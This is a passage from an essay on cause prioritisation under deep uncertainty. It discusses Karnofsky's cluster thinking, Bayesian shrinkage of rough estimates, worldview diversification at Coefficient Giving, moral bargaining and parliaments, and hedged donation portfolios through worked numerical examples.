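| Background Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A′ with Z | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| B′ with Z | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A′ is better than B′ to degree 0.5 without the background, but B′ is better than A′ to degree 0.5 once the background is added, even though adding it doesn't change the difference between them on any assignment.

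Vinding answers that this may not be a defect. If we care about the range of plausible totals, the background can matter, because it changes which assignments produce the best and worst totals. Vinding adds that the reversal can happen only where maximality gives no ranking, and that maximality's implications are worse.

This defence is hard to accept for choices about the far future, where the background is everything else that will ever happen. Suppose the rest of the world is worth 1,000 on M3, −1,000 on M2 and 0 on M1 and M4. The total then ranges from −988 to 1,000 with A, and from −992 to 1,005 with B. B now has the higher midpoint (6.5 versus 6), and the score is so close to zero that it provides almost no guidance. A donor can avoid this by measuring every action against doing nothing, but then the ranking depends on the choice of baseline.

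Clifton would rather take the midpoint of the differences between two actions, because any background the actions share cancels out of every difference. That rule can produce cycles. Suppose three actions are worth (1, 1, −2), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, 0, 0) under three probability assignments. The first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each time with a midpoint of 0.5. Clifton isn't sure that this is fatal for graded preferences.

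Clifton's main concern, which DiGiovanni shares, is that the endpoints of these ranges are too vague to locate. If A's worst value were −40 instead of −36, B would rank above A. The preference for B over C is less sensitive to such changes, since B's worst value would have to double, from −6 to −12, before the two tied. Vinding accepts that verdicts close to zero are too vague to use, but expects this zone to be much narrower than the one in which maximality gives no recommendation. Vinding also suggests comparing the strategy that seems best with the one that seems worst, because the gap between them is larger but the vagueness is not necessarily greater. DiGiovanni replies that the vagueness may be severe enough to make these comparisons unusable too.

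The bed nets seem to be a case of this kind. With p between 0.3 and 0.7, their expected value runs from −11 to 13, and they are better than doing nothing to degree 0.08. If the donor had set the upper limit for p at 0.66, that degree would be slightly negative.

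## Cluster thinking and limits on the weight of uncertain models

A donor who doesn't want to give every probability assignment a veto could let the less trustworthy ones have less influence. In a 2014 essay for GiveWell, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky defended a version of this idea for models. He contrasted two ways of making a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds a single model of the world, makes a best guess at each quantity in it and accepts whatever conclusion follows. In cluster thinking, a person looks at the choice from several perspectives, notes which action each one supports, and weighs these conclusions against each other, limiting how much the uncertain ones can count.

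Karnofsky's example is a choice between two charities. One vaccinates children against rotavirus, a common cause of severe diarrhoea. The other does basic research that might improve the odds of people eventually colonising space. The sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each. For the vaccine charity, this is the reduction in a child's risk of death divided by the cost of vaccinating the child. The sequence thinker halves the result in case the costs or the evidence are misleading, and again in case the organisation is not competent. For the space charity, the estimate is the change in the probability of colonisation times the number of lives colonisation would be worth, divided by the charity's budget. The sequence thinker cuts this estimate by 95 per cent because it is speculative, then by 75 per cent for doubts about the organisation, 80 per cent because experts seem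 to prefer the vaccine charity, and another 95 per cent because charities like the vaccine charity have a better track record.

These cuts leave a quarter of the first estimate and 1/8,000 of the second. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the first, and a guess that colonisation would allow trillions of future lives can easily make it that high.

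The cluster thinker considers the same facts but chooses the vaccine charity. The space charity's calculation counts only a little in its favour because the calculation is very uncertain. The vaccine charity also has a good estimate, and it is favoured by expert opinion, its track record and the quality of its organisation. The cluster thinker is fairly confident about all of these. Karnofsky describes the uncertain perspectives as "sandboxed", a programming term for running untrusted software where it can't affect the rest of a computer. For the cluster thinker, an uncertain argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is 10 times as promising.

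Karnofsky calls a view robust if it would survive more information, which is different from being precise. Someone might assign a 50 per cent chance both to a coin landing heads and to a charity failing for some unforeseen reason. These estimates are equally precise, but only the one about the coin is robust.

The essay doesn't give a formula for the limit, but the running example can illustrate one possible formula. Suppose the donor thinks M1 is the most speculative of the four models and lets it count for at most 10 units in either direction. A's 48 and B's 15 on M1 then both count as 10.

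| Action | Average with M1 in full | Average with M1 capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −3.5 |
| B | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| C | 1.25 | 1.25 |

B now ranks first, as it would with any cap below 46, so the donor doesn't have to choose the cap precisely. If A's value on M1 rose from 48 to 48,000, its uncapped average would be about 12,000, but its capped average would stay at −3.5.

### Arguments for limiting uncertain models

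Karnofsky argues that a single mistake can ruin a long chain of reasoning. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions that would have to hold for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later, to be worth paying for. He gave nine of them a probability of 80 per cent and the other 50 per cent, for a combined probability of 0.8⁹ × 0.5, or about 1 in 15. If the condition at 50 per cent should have been at 0.001 per cent, the combined probability falls to about 1 in 750,000. Leaving out a condition with a low probability would have the same effect. Others who split the question into steps have reached answers from 1 in 3 to 1 in 2,500.

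Karnofsky expects such mistakes mostly to make unusual plans look too good, but a chain can also make a plan look too bad. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy, has described repeatedly disagreeing with people at an effective altruism conference who said that a particular policy or technical win wouldn't matter without some other, harder win. Levin thought that the harder win might well never come, and that the first could still matter a great deal without it. Suppose the harder win has a 10 per cent chance, and the first is worth 100 units if both happen. Counting only that route, the first win is worth 10 units. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that the first win is worth 50 units when the harder one fails, its value rises to 19. A sequence thinker who thinks of this second route can include it, so the example shows a bad habit that can be avoided. The evidence that sequence thinkers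 are especially prone to it is anecdotal.

Karnofsky also appeals to the record of good forecasters. He quotes the election forecaster Nate Silver on the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people who draw on many ideas tend to predict better than people who rely on one big idea. Karnofsky adds that if one component of a forecasting system that combines several models disagreed with the others by a factor of 10 billion, it would probably contain a coding error.

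The evidence for combining forecasts is good, but it concerns averaging predictions, while cluster thinking averages recommendations. Suppose flood insurance is worth buying if the chance of a flood is above 10 per cent, and three equally good models give chances of 1, 1 and 40 per cent. Two of the three models imply going without insurance. But the average forecast is 14 per cent, which implies buying it, and the evidence for combining forecasts supports using the average.

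Averaging predictions doesn't limit the influence of extreme claims either. If the donor gives M1 a weight of only 1 per cent, divides the rest equally among the other models and maximises expected value, the donor will still choose A once its value on M1 passes about 1,040. Forecasters' success is therefore a reason to use several models, but Karnofsky needs a separate argument for limiting the influence of any one of them.

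His idea of "regression to normality" may provide one. Under it, the stranger the action an argument supports, the more robust the argument has to be. Karnofsky imagines a drunk person who has found an argument for jumping from a height. Adjusting the calculation for drunkenness wouldn't help much, because the same impaired mind would choose the adjustment. A fixed limit on what uncertain arguments can justify is safer. Karnofsky thinks nearly everyone needs some of this caution, especially when an argument recommends doing clear harm now for speculative benefits later. He concedes that it can also encourage people to conform to highly problematic beliefs.

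This seems a good argument against jumping, because we know how things usually turn out for people who stay where they are. Giving to a well-regarded health charity is also normal, but nobody knows how such gifts affect the next thousand years. Setting a higher bar for strange plans can protect a donor from fanciful ones, but it gives no reason to think the ordinary plan has a good total effect.

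### Why Karnofsky still values sequence thinking

Cluster thinking is hard to check from outside. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, worried in the comments that someone with ten arguments for a view could lose one and fall back on the other nine. Karnofsky agreed that this was a danger and admitted that he often mistakes rationalisation for a justified view, and vice versa.

Sequence thinking lets other people see and dispute each step of an argument. It also lets people follow an argument that conflicts with conventional wisdom, and makes it harder to ignore how large a problem is. Karnofsky says he was slow to accept the benefits of letting workers migrate and the greater cost-effectiveness of aid to poor countries, because the arguments looked naive. He later found that people had researched them more thoroughly than he had thought. He even believes that the world needs more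 sequence thinking than cluster thinking.

He usually explores with sequence thinking and makes the final choice with cluster thinking. But he makes an exception for bets on new ideas that are probably flawed in their current form, if acting on the ideas will lead people to test and improve them. He regards the founding of GiveWell as such a bet.

### Shrinking large estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky had already given a mathematical reason to distrust large, rough estimates. One of his examples is the website BeerAdvocate, which ranked beers as if each had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66 out of 5. A beer with one five-star review scored 3.78, and a beer with a hundred scored 4.88.

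The equivalent of the site average for a charity is the donor's prior, a probability distribution for the charity's value before the donor sees any estimate of it. Suppose the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1, and an estimate x has a normally distributed error with variance s². Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, weights the prior and the estimate by the inverse of their variances:

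adjusted value = (0 × 1 + x × 1/s²) / (1 + 1/s²) = x / (1 + s²).

| Estimate | Error variance | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |

The estimate of 10 has a much higher adjusted value than the estimate of 100 because it is more reliable. Further evidence can reduce the gap. Ten estimates of 100 with independent errors, each with a variance of 100, would give an adjusted value of about 9.1 instead of 0.99.

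In the last row, the typical error is as large as the estimate. Karnofsky uses this case to answer Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if you refuse. Simply discounting the threat for being unlikely doesn't help, because a large enough threat can justify paying even if it is 99.99 per cent likely to be false. But if the estimate and the standard deviation of its error are both X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). When X is above 1, this value falls as X grows, so a larger threat is a weaker reason to pay.

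This result depends heavily on the prior. If the prior is a bell curve with variance 1, a true value of 10 is about 10⁻²² times as likely as a value of 0, so the donor has nearly ruled out large effects before seeing any evidence. Commenting on the post, the philosopher Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust estimates towards a prior but denied that a bell curve was the right prior for the mugger.

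Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much the prior can matter even for ordinary charities. He took a published estimate that treating a parasitic disease could save a life for about $100, and assumed it described a charity in the top 5 per cent. A typical charity treating the disease then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 per cent of these charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but for about $260 if they differ by a factor of only 10.

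Shrinkage towards zero also never reverses a sign, because x/(1 + s²) is positive whenever x is. It makes large estimates smaller but does not help determine whether the effect is good or bad. In the last row of the table, the chance that the true value is positive is 50.4 per cent, up from 50 per cent before the estimate. The sign can change only if the prior mean is not zero. For example, an estimate of +1 with an error variance of 4 becomes −0.2 if the prior mean is −0.5.

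Whether shrinkage settles the sign of the bed nets' total effect depends on the donor's prior for the far effects. The near benefit is about 1 unit, and people have measured it fairly well. Suppose the donor estimates the far effect at +30 or −30, with an error just as large. If the donor assumes that far effects average zero and rarely exceed 2 or 3 units (a standard deviation of 1), the estimate shrinks to about +0.03 or −0.03, and the total is positive either way. If the prior's mean were −2 instead, the total would be about −1. If its mean were zero but its standard deviation were 30, the far effect would shrink only to +15 or −15, which is still enough to decide the sign. A donor who is clueless about the far effects can't justify a narrow prior centred on zero.

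### Combining models that disagree

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, extends this method to any number of models. He compares two bets that each have an expected value of $50. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a little-known business goes public, and the investor guesses that the chance of this is 50 per cent. The estimate for the business would probably change more if the investor learned more, and Karnofsky uses the likely size of this change to measure a model's uncertainty. If the models' errors are normal and uncorrelated, each model gets a weight of one divided by its variance. The investor's poor record with past investments could then outweigh the estimate for the business but not the one for the coin.

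Beckstead tested the formula on two models, one with an estimate of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 10, the other with an estimate of 10,000 and a standard deviation of 100. The combined estimate is 1,089. Beckstead thought it should be much closer to 10,000, since the second model makes a value near 1,000 almost impossible. Karnofsky found the result reasonable because the first model rules out values far from 1,000 even more strongly. But another commenter, Owen Cotton-Barratt, pointed out that when two such precise estimates are so far apart, one of the models is probably badly wrong, and the truth is unlikely to lie in between. He advised rechecking the assumptions.

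If exactly one model is right, the usual approach is to weight each model's expected value by its probability of being right. Extreme claims then dominate again. In an example that accompanies the paper, Karnofsky combined three models using a method that gives a value a high probability only if no model gives it a very low one. According to figures he gave in the comments on the GiveWell essay, the most speculative model had a mean of about 156 billion by itself, but the combination had a mean of only 5,289. Someone who assumed that exactly one of the three was right, and gave the speculative one a 1 per cent chance, would get an expected value above 1.5 billion.

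Karnofsky defends his method by arguing that models are usually overlapping ways of looking at the same question. Expert opinion and a charity's track record, for example, can both be informative. But this description doesn't fit rival accounts of whether a larger population makes extinction more or less likely, because at most one of them can be right about the direction of the effect.

### When scale matters

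Robert Wiblin, another commenter, objected that limiting a model's weight can mean ignoring real differences in scale. He imagined a donor who believes the solar system is all there is, and who gives a space charity full marks for potential impact but still prefers a charity that helps people now. Scientists then discover 100 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each. The space charity already had full marks, so the donor's choice doesn't change, even though the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking, but that its failures come when the stakes are highest.

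Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might also keep the same choice. Even more oddly, the shrinkage formula can make the space charity look worse after the discovery. If the estimate and the size of its error both double from 10 to 20, the adjusted value falls from 0.10 to 0.05. This seems wrong when the discovery is certain. A donor who learns that more is at stake should also expect actions in general to have a wider range of effects, and so should widen the prior. If the prior's standard deviation also doubles, the adjusted value doubles to 0.20.

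Part of the difference in scale may come from inconsistent accounting. Carl Shulman pointed out in the comments that people often count effects on future generations for one cause but not for another. He argued that if they made the most ambitious case for each cause, the leading causes wouldn't be ten orders of magnitude apart, though they might differ in sign. Karnofsky agreed that this would bring the estimates closer together, but thought that guesses about indirect effects would still make a large difference.

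A limit on speculative benefits also limits speculative warnings. Beckstead imagined someone who objects to an action because it would be weird, rude and against company policy, and who can also imagine a way it would cause a nuclear meltdown. The meltdown argument may be the least certain but the most important. In the running example, suppose M4 is the speculative model and counts for at most 10 units in either direction. A then has the highest average, at 12.5, and would still have it if its loss on M4 were 36,000 instead of 36.

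Karnofsky answered that certainty limits a perspective's weight but doesn't determine it. A moderately certain argument can matter a lot if it concerns something very important, though an extremely uncertain one can matter only a little. This answer handles the case of a meltdown that an engineer considers a real possibility. It helps less with consequences centuries away, where every argument is extremely uncertain.

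### Whether the most reliable model is reliable enough

GiveWell now makes many of its corrections inside its models. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, from December 2023, explains how it tries to avoid the optimiser's curse, which is that people who pick the highest of many rough estimates tend to pick ones that are too high by chance. One trial found that treating children for intestinal worms raised their adult incomes by 10 per cent. GiveWell counts only 13 per cent of this effect, partly because nobody has replicated the result. But it takes the evidence on seasonal malaria medicine more or less at face value, because several good trials agree.

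Noah Haber, who won a prize for criticising GiveWell's models, suggested ranking programmes by a low estimate, such as the 20th percentile of their possible cost-effectiveness. GiveWell declined because it had already built its doubts into its inputs and didn't want to correct for them twice. It still relies mostly on its best guesses and gives some weight to expert opinion and track records, but it hasn't settled how much. GiveWell also says it doesn't know whether its adjustments bring it closer to the truth, because it rarely observes the true values.

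Anthony DiGiovanni raises a more basic problem with using cluster thinking to judge far effects. Even if we can tell which of our models are most likely to be missing something important, we still have to compare actions using the best one, and it may be too poor to support any comparison. For example, suppose one model estimates the far effect of bed nets at +5 with a standard deviation of 30, and another at −200 with a standard deviation of 300. Karnofsky's formula gives the first model a hundred times the weight of the second. The combined estimate is about +3, but its standard deviation is still about 30, so the chance that the far effect is good is about 54 per cent. Even that figure takes the two estimates and their standard deviations as given. If the donor has no reason to prefer +5 to −5 as the first model's estimate, they can't tell whether the far effect is more likely to be good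 or bad.

Cluster thinkers may answer that outside perspectives, such as a good track record or a rule that has usually worked, depend less on any detailed model. DiGiovanni doubts that success on familiar problems is much of a guide to very long-run effects, and he has the same doubt about the claim that cluster thinking itself has worked well. He allows that someone could share these doubts and still prefer cluster thinking to sequence thinking.

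## Worldview diversification and hedged portfolios

A donor with enough money can fund causes favoured by several of the perspectives that a cluster thinker weighs, rather than choosing one perspective. Coefficient Giving, a large American grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, explains in *Worldview Diversification* why it does this. Much of the money it directs comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It uses "worldview" to mean a set of moral and empirical assumptions that yields its own ranking of causes. Different worldviews might favour malaria nets, campaigns against factory farming, or pandemic prevention.

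### Karnofsky's case in 2016

*Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky 2016) illustrates the problem by comparing charities that help people with campaigns that help hens. GiveWell estimated at the time that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gets two years of life that is 25 per cent better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, which is 10,000 times as many years as a dollar given to the foundation. The campaigns are the better choice for someone who values a hen's year at even a hundredth of a human's, and worthless to someone who thinks hens don't matter. The two are about equal only if a hen counts for roughly 1/10,000 of a human, and it would be a coincidence if the right value were that close to 1/10,000.

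This suggests giving all the money to the best worldview. Karnofsky agrees that fear of failure is no reason to divide it among several, because a philanthropist who does no good suffers nothing comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. His first argument for dividing it is diminishing returns. He guesses that once a cause like farm animal welfare receives tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much.

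Suppose a funder has ten equal sums to divide among ten worldviews. One sum does 5 units of good if spent on the best worldview and 1 unit if spent on any other, and spending all ten sums on one worldview does only twice as much good as spending one. Putting everything into the best worldview then does 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while putting one sum into each does 5 + 9 = 14. If one sum does k times as much good in the best worldview as in any other, concentrating does more good only when 2k > k + 9, which means k must be above 9.

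The case for spreading money across worldviews is stronger if the estimates are mistaken. In Karnofsky's variation, one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units per sum and another is worth nothing, but nobody knows which. Spreading the money then does slightly more than 1,000 units of good, while concentrating it does about 200 on average, because the funder has only a one-in-ten chance of picking the right worldview.

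The argument fails if the worldviews differ too much in expected value, as Karnofsky acknowledges. For example, a 1 per cent chance that a hen's year matters as much as a human's is enough to make the hen campaigns 100 times as good as the nets in expectation. Karnofsky says he considers the plausible worldviews roughly similar in expected value, and attributes this to something like cluster thinking. So a reader who rejects limits on the influence of extreme claims will probably reject this argument too.

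Karnofsky's second argument doesn't need a common measure of value. He imagines people with different values negotiating behind a veil of ignorance, before any of them knows how much money each will have. They might agree that anyone who ends up far richer than the rest should put some money into everyone's favourite causes. If ten times the money does only twice the good, a rich person who keeps a tenth of their money for their own cause still does half as much good there, while the other causes gain a great deal. Karnofsky thinks a funder should act as if they had made such an agreement.

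He also lists practical benefits. Staff who already know several fields can expand quickly if the organisation's priorities change, and can advise donors with different views. A funder that backs ten unrelated long shots, each with a 20 per cent chance of success, has an 89 per cent chance of at least one success, so having none would suggest that something was wrong. These benefits apply mostly to large organisations, and Karnofsky did not recommend worldview diversification to someone giving $100 or even $100,000 a year.

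### Worldviews without a common scale

The newer statement came out around the time of the name change, according to a newsletter by Jeremy Klemin. It keeps diminishing returns and the practical benefits as supporting arguments but drops the veil of ignorance. Coefficient Giving now considers the most compelling argument to be that worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning that they have no obvious shared scale for comparison. In 2016, Karnofsky raised this possibility mainly as a doubt about his expected-value argument.

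The list of worldviews has changed as well. Karnofsky gave examples in 2016 but said that the organisation hadn't worked out which worldviews it found most compelling. In January 2018 it named three main ones: one focused on the long-term future, and two focused on the near term, with and without animals. Coefficient Giving now names four:

- Global Health and Wellbeing, which looks for measurable gains, often for very poor people.
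- Global Catastrophic Risk, which aims to prevent unlikely but extreme harm.
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which values improvements that build on one another.
- Animal-Inclusive, which extends moral concern to other animals.

The organisation planned to fund science, which was not a separate worldview in the 2018 list, partly because scientific expertise would be useful under any worldview.

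A common scale is hard to find because the choice of unit can reverse which option looks better, even when the funder's credences stay the same. Suppose a funder thinks a hen's year is equally likely to be worth a hundredth or a millionth of a human's. Measured in human years, a hen's year is worth about 0.005 on average, and the campaigns do about 50 times as much good per dollar as the nets. Measured in hen years, a human year is worth about 500,000 on average, and the nets do about 50 times as much good per dollar as the campaigns.

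This is a good reason to distrust the calculation, but it doesn't show that the funder should split the money, because someone who can't compare two worldviews could follow the more credible one. Justifying a split requires a further principle, such as fairness between the worldviews. Coefficient Giving says it generally allocates money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, without a precise formula, and accepts that it will therefore "fail to maximize impact by any single standard".

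### Ways to set the shares

The simplest method is to give each worldview a fixed bucket of money. In January 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to put at least half of its available capital into improving the long-term future and about 10 per cent into straightforward charity, such as GiveWell's recommendations. Each bucket would have its own standard for judging grants.

Another method is to make the shares proportional to credences. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor, Jane, who has 60 per cent credence in a moral theory that favours deworming pills and 40 per cent in one that favours local soup kitchens. Each theory rates its own cause as five times as good as the other. If Jane treats the theories as having a common scale and spends d per cent of her money on deworming, the expected value is

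0.6 × (100 + 4d) + 0.4 × (500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

Expected value is highest when d is 100, so maximising it means giving all the money to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it more intuitive to split the money 60 to 40.

But a proportional split can waste all of it. In another of their examples, Jane is torn equally between total utilitarianism, on which creating happy people is good, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, their effects cancel out. Both theories would prefer her to buy malaria nets. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. The theories value the result at

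- total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m
- anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m

Kaczmarek and colleagues treat each theory as a trader who owns a share of the budget equal to Jane's credence in that theory. The traders may make a deal if both gain from it. The method uses the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the deal with the highest product of the two gains. It measures these gains relative to what would happen if each trader spent its own share.

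| Allocation | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half fertility, half contraception (no deal) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% fertility, 90% nets | 3.7 | 1.7 | 6.3 |
| All nets | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The traders therefore agree to put everything into nets. If Jane's credence in total utilitarianism were 60 per cent, the proportional split would score 2 on that theory and −2 on anti-natalism, so the utilitarian trader would have less to gain from a deal and could demand more. The highest product would then come from giving about 12 per cent to fertility and 88 per cent to nets.

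Multiplying all of one theory's values by ten doesn't change which deal is reached, because it multiplies the product of gains by ten for every possible deal. Bargaining therefore doesn't need a common scale, and a theory doesn't get more money just because it assigns enormous value to the cause it ranks highest. But the deal depends on the nets being good by both theories' standards. An anti-natalist who thought that nets raise the population might refuse it.

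Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine a version in which the credence in each theory determines how much its gain counts in the product, not its share of the money. They point out that there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining between two moral theories failed, so someone has to stipulate the starting point for measuring gains.

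Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also show that the result can depend on which decisions are bargained over together. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless people or work on extinction risk. One of her theories gives most weight to the second choice and the other gives most weight to the first. If she considers the choices together, she can follow each theory on the choice to which it gives more weight, and in their numbers the result is worth 9 on both theories. If she considers them separately, bargaining leads to a coin toss each time, which is worth 0 on average on both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that she should treat all the decisions she can make together as one choice, which here includes both.

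In the 2019 draft of *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one way of maximising expected value across moral theories. The published version leaves the question open.

In a moral parliament, each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain and then vote. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the idea in 2009, as *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* recounts. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) favour proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30 per cent of the votes has a 30 per cent chance of winning, so even a small delegation has something to trade.

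The method a funder uses to handle uncertainty between worldviews can affect the allocation more than the credences it gives them. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, simulated a parliament whose delegates reflected the moral views that effective altruists reported in a 2019 survey, and used it to divide money among nine hypothetical projects in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk. Following the most popular theory favoured work on catastrophic risk. Maximising expected value across theories put the money into shrimp welfare and AI safety, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and bargaining spread the money across several causes. A funder who is unsure which worldview is right therefore also has to choose among methods whose recommendations differ as much as those of the worldviews.

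### Gains that fixed budgets miss

In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuño Sempere objects that fixed annual budgets lead a funder to trade off causes at inconsistent rates. In his example, the good done by one cause is measured in greens and the good done by another in reds. The funder's choices in the first year imply that 10 greens are better than 2 reds and that 3 reds are better than 5 greens, so one green is worth between 0.2 and 0.6 reds.

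In the second year, opportunities for greens get worse and those for reds get better, but the budgets stay the same. Sempere shows this year only in pictures, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose the funder makes a $1 million grant that yields 2 greens and turns down one of the same size that would have yielded 4 reds. This implies that one green is worth more than 2 reds, which contradicts the first year.

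The inconsistency leaves both worldviews worse off than they could be. Suppose the first-year grants were also $1 million each. If the funder moves $1 million from reds to greens in the first year, it loses 3 reds and gains 5 greens. If it moves $1 million back in the second year, it loses 2 greens and gains 4 reds. Over the two years, it gains 3 greens and 1 red.

One reply is that the funder could allow trades between worldviews. In this example, it would lend $1 million from the red budget to the green budget for a year. Sempere accepts that trading could fix the problem but considers it a hack, because the exchange rate would depend on arbitrary things such as which side bargains harder. Sempere would prefer the funder to estimate how much it values different outcomes relative to each other and use those values for every cause. Sempere guesses that better estimates would cost less than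 $10 million, which is little for a foundation with tens of billions of dollars.

Another reply is that no such rate exists. A person may hold several value systems without there being a best way to combine them, and asking for the right exchange rate assumes that there is one. This is a fair answer to the proposal for a single rate, but not to the complaint about missed gains. The loan produces more greens and more reds, which is better whether or not the two can be compared. The funder does, however, need to forecast that the second year will be better for reds than the first. Such forecasts are hard to make for speculative causes, where Sempere calls the existing estimates very rudimentary. Stable budgets also help specialist staff to plan, so some of the gains may be worth giving up.

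### Redrawing the worldviews

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell likes worldview diversification but thinks that the usual worldviews don't justify giving to global health. If the reason for funding nets is a worldview that counts only humans and only the near term, it relies on two exclusions that Chappell finds hard to defend. Chappell proposes these replacements:

- Pure suffering reduction, which includes animal welfare.
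- Reliable growth in humanity's capacities, which includes most global health work.
- Long shots with very large possible benefits, which include reducing extinction risk.

Under this scheme, donors disagree mainly about how far to trust speculative calculations and how much a healthy human life contributes to everything else. Some projects would change categories. For instance, care for the dying does little for future capacity, so it would have to compete with animal welfare for funding.

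Chappell describes the change as radical in theory and conservative in practice. A critic on the EA Forum doubted that practice would change so little, arguing that a funder who wanted to increase capacity would spend more on education and choose beneficiaries by how much they could later contribute. Chappell replied that saving lives in poor countries is so cheap that it would probably still do well.

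The proposal has a more serious difficulty for a donor worried about far effects, because Chappell's defence of global health relies on a strong prior assumption that saving and improving lives has good indirect effects. A donor who is clueless about the long-run effects of bed nets has no grounds for that assumption. The older worldview ignored the far future, so donors who held it at least didn't have to judge whether those effects were good.

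### Offsetting one action's harm with another's benefit

Funders can also divide money to hedge, so that their grants do well as a whole even if one of them does harm. This differs from worldview diversification, which aims to give each worldview some of what it recommends. St Jules (2020) argues in *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* that hedging can sometimes reduce cluelessness.

Suppose there are two models and two actions:

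| Action | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | −4 |
| Y | −4 | 10 |
| Half of each | 3 | 3 |

X and Y each do harm on one model, so neither passes a test that requires an action to beat doing nothing on both models. Splitting the money equally between them passes, as does any split that gives X between about 29 and 71 per cent. A coin toss between X and Y has the same expected values as the equal split, but the donor then funds only one of them. A donor who tests X and Y separately might reject both. A later section discusses this danger using a pair of bets devised by Adam Elga.

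A hedge is possible only if the benefits are large enough compared with the harms. If X is worth a on the first model and −b on the second, and Y is worth −c on the first and d on the second, then some mixture is positive on both models exactly when

a × d > b × c.

In the example, the product of the benefits is 100, which is greater than the product of the harms, 16. If both harms were 12 instead of 4, the product of the harms would be 144 and no mixture would work. The donor doesn't need to compare the first model's units with the second's, because changing one model's units multiplies both products by the same amount. But within each model, the effects of X and Y have to be on the same scale.

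The hedge also works only if X and Y do harm on different models. If the donor adds a third model on which X and Y are both worth −4, every mixture is worth −4 there, so the hedge fails. The donor therefore needs to know quite a lot about how each action does harm.

The running example has no good hedge for A, because A loses 36 on M4 and no other action in the table gains more than 1 there. Suppose the donor finds a new action, H, that is worth −10, 0, 2 and 20 on the four models. Putting a third of the money into A and two thirds into H yields about 9.3, 4, 1.3 and 1.3. This mix is better than C on every model, even though A and H are each worse than doing nothing on one. However, its equal-weight average is 4, lower than A's average of 6.

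St Jules considers three programmes, for global health, farmed animals and wild animals. The first two might harm animals they aren't meant to help, but a budget divided in the ratio 1:4:5 has positive expected effects on all three groups. Nicolas Mace objected in the comments that if the effects on the three groups can be added together, at least one programme must be better than doing nothing even if funded alone. The worst cases for the whole budget add up to a positive total, and that total is a weighted sum of the programmes' own worst cases, so at least one of those must be positive. A donor could fund that programme alone, and a donor who is clueless about every programme couldn't have built the hedge.

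St Jules accepted this for the example but gave two exceptions. First, the donor may be unable to add effects on people to effects on animals, for the reasons Coefficient Giving gives. Second, the programmes' effects may be linked. For example, if one programme is worth anything from −1 to 2 and the other is always worth 1 minus that amount, each might do harm, but together they are always worth 1. X and Y are linked in this way because one of them succeeds whichever model is right.

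A commenter called Pagw applied the idea to a real choice. Saving a life from malaria might add 60 years of human life, and if the person or their descendants eventually ate as much meat as people in rich countries do, there might be 10 more farmed animals alive at any time, or 600 animal-years in total. Pagw assumed that a dollar to the Humane League, an animal charity, kept hens out of cages for 10 hen-years, and that this was a tenth as good as sparing them farm life altogether. A donation of $600, about a fifth of the cost of saving the life, would then offset the harm. St Jules liked the approach but worried that cage-free campaigns might do harm, at least in the short term, because more hens die on cage-free farms. Effects in later generations could also outweigh everything in the calculation.

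It is also unclear whose portfolio should pass the test. If other donors already fund Y generously, a donor who gives only to X may make the combined portfolio better. St Jules doubts that there is any fundamental reason to judge effective altruists' donations as a group. Vasco Grilo, another commenter, would consider the portfolio of the whole universe, which would make it very hard for donors to tell whether their donations complete a hedge.

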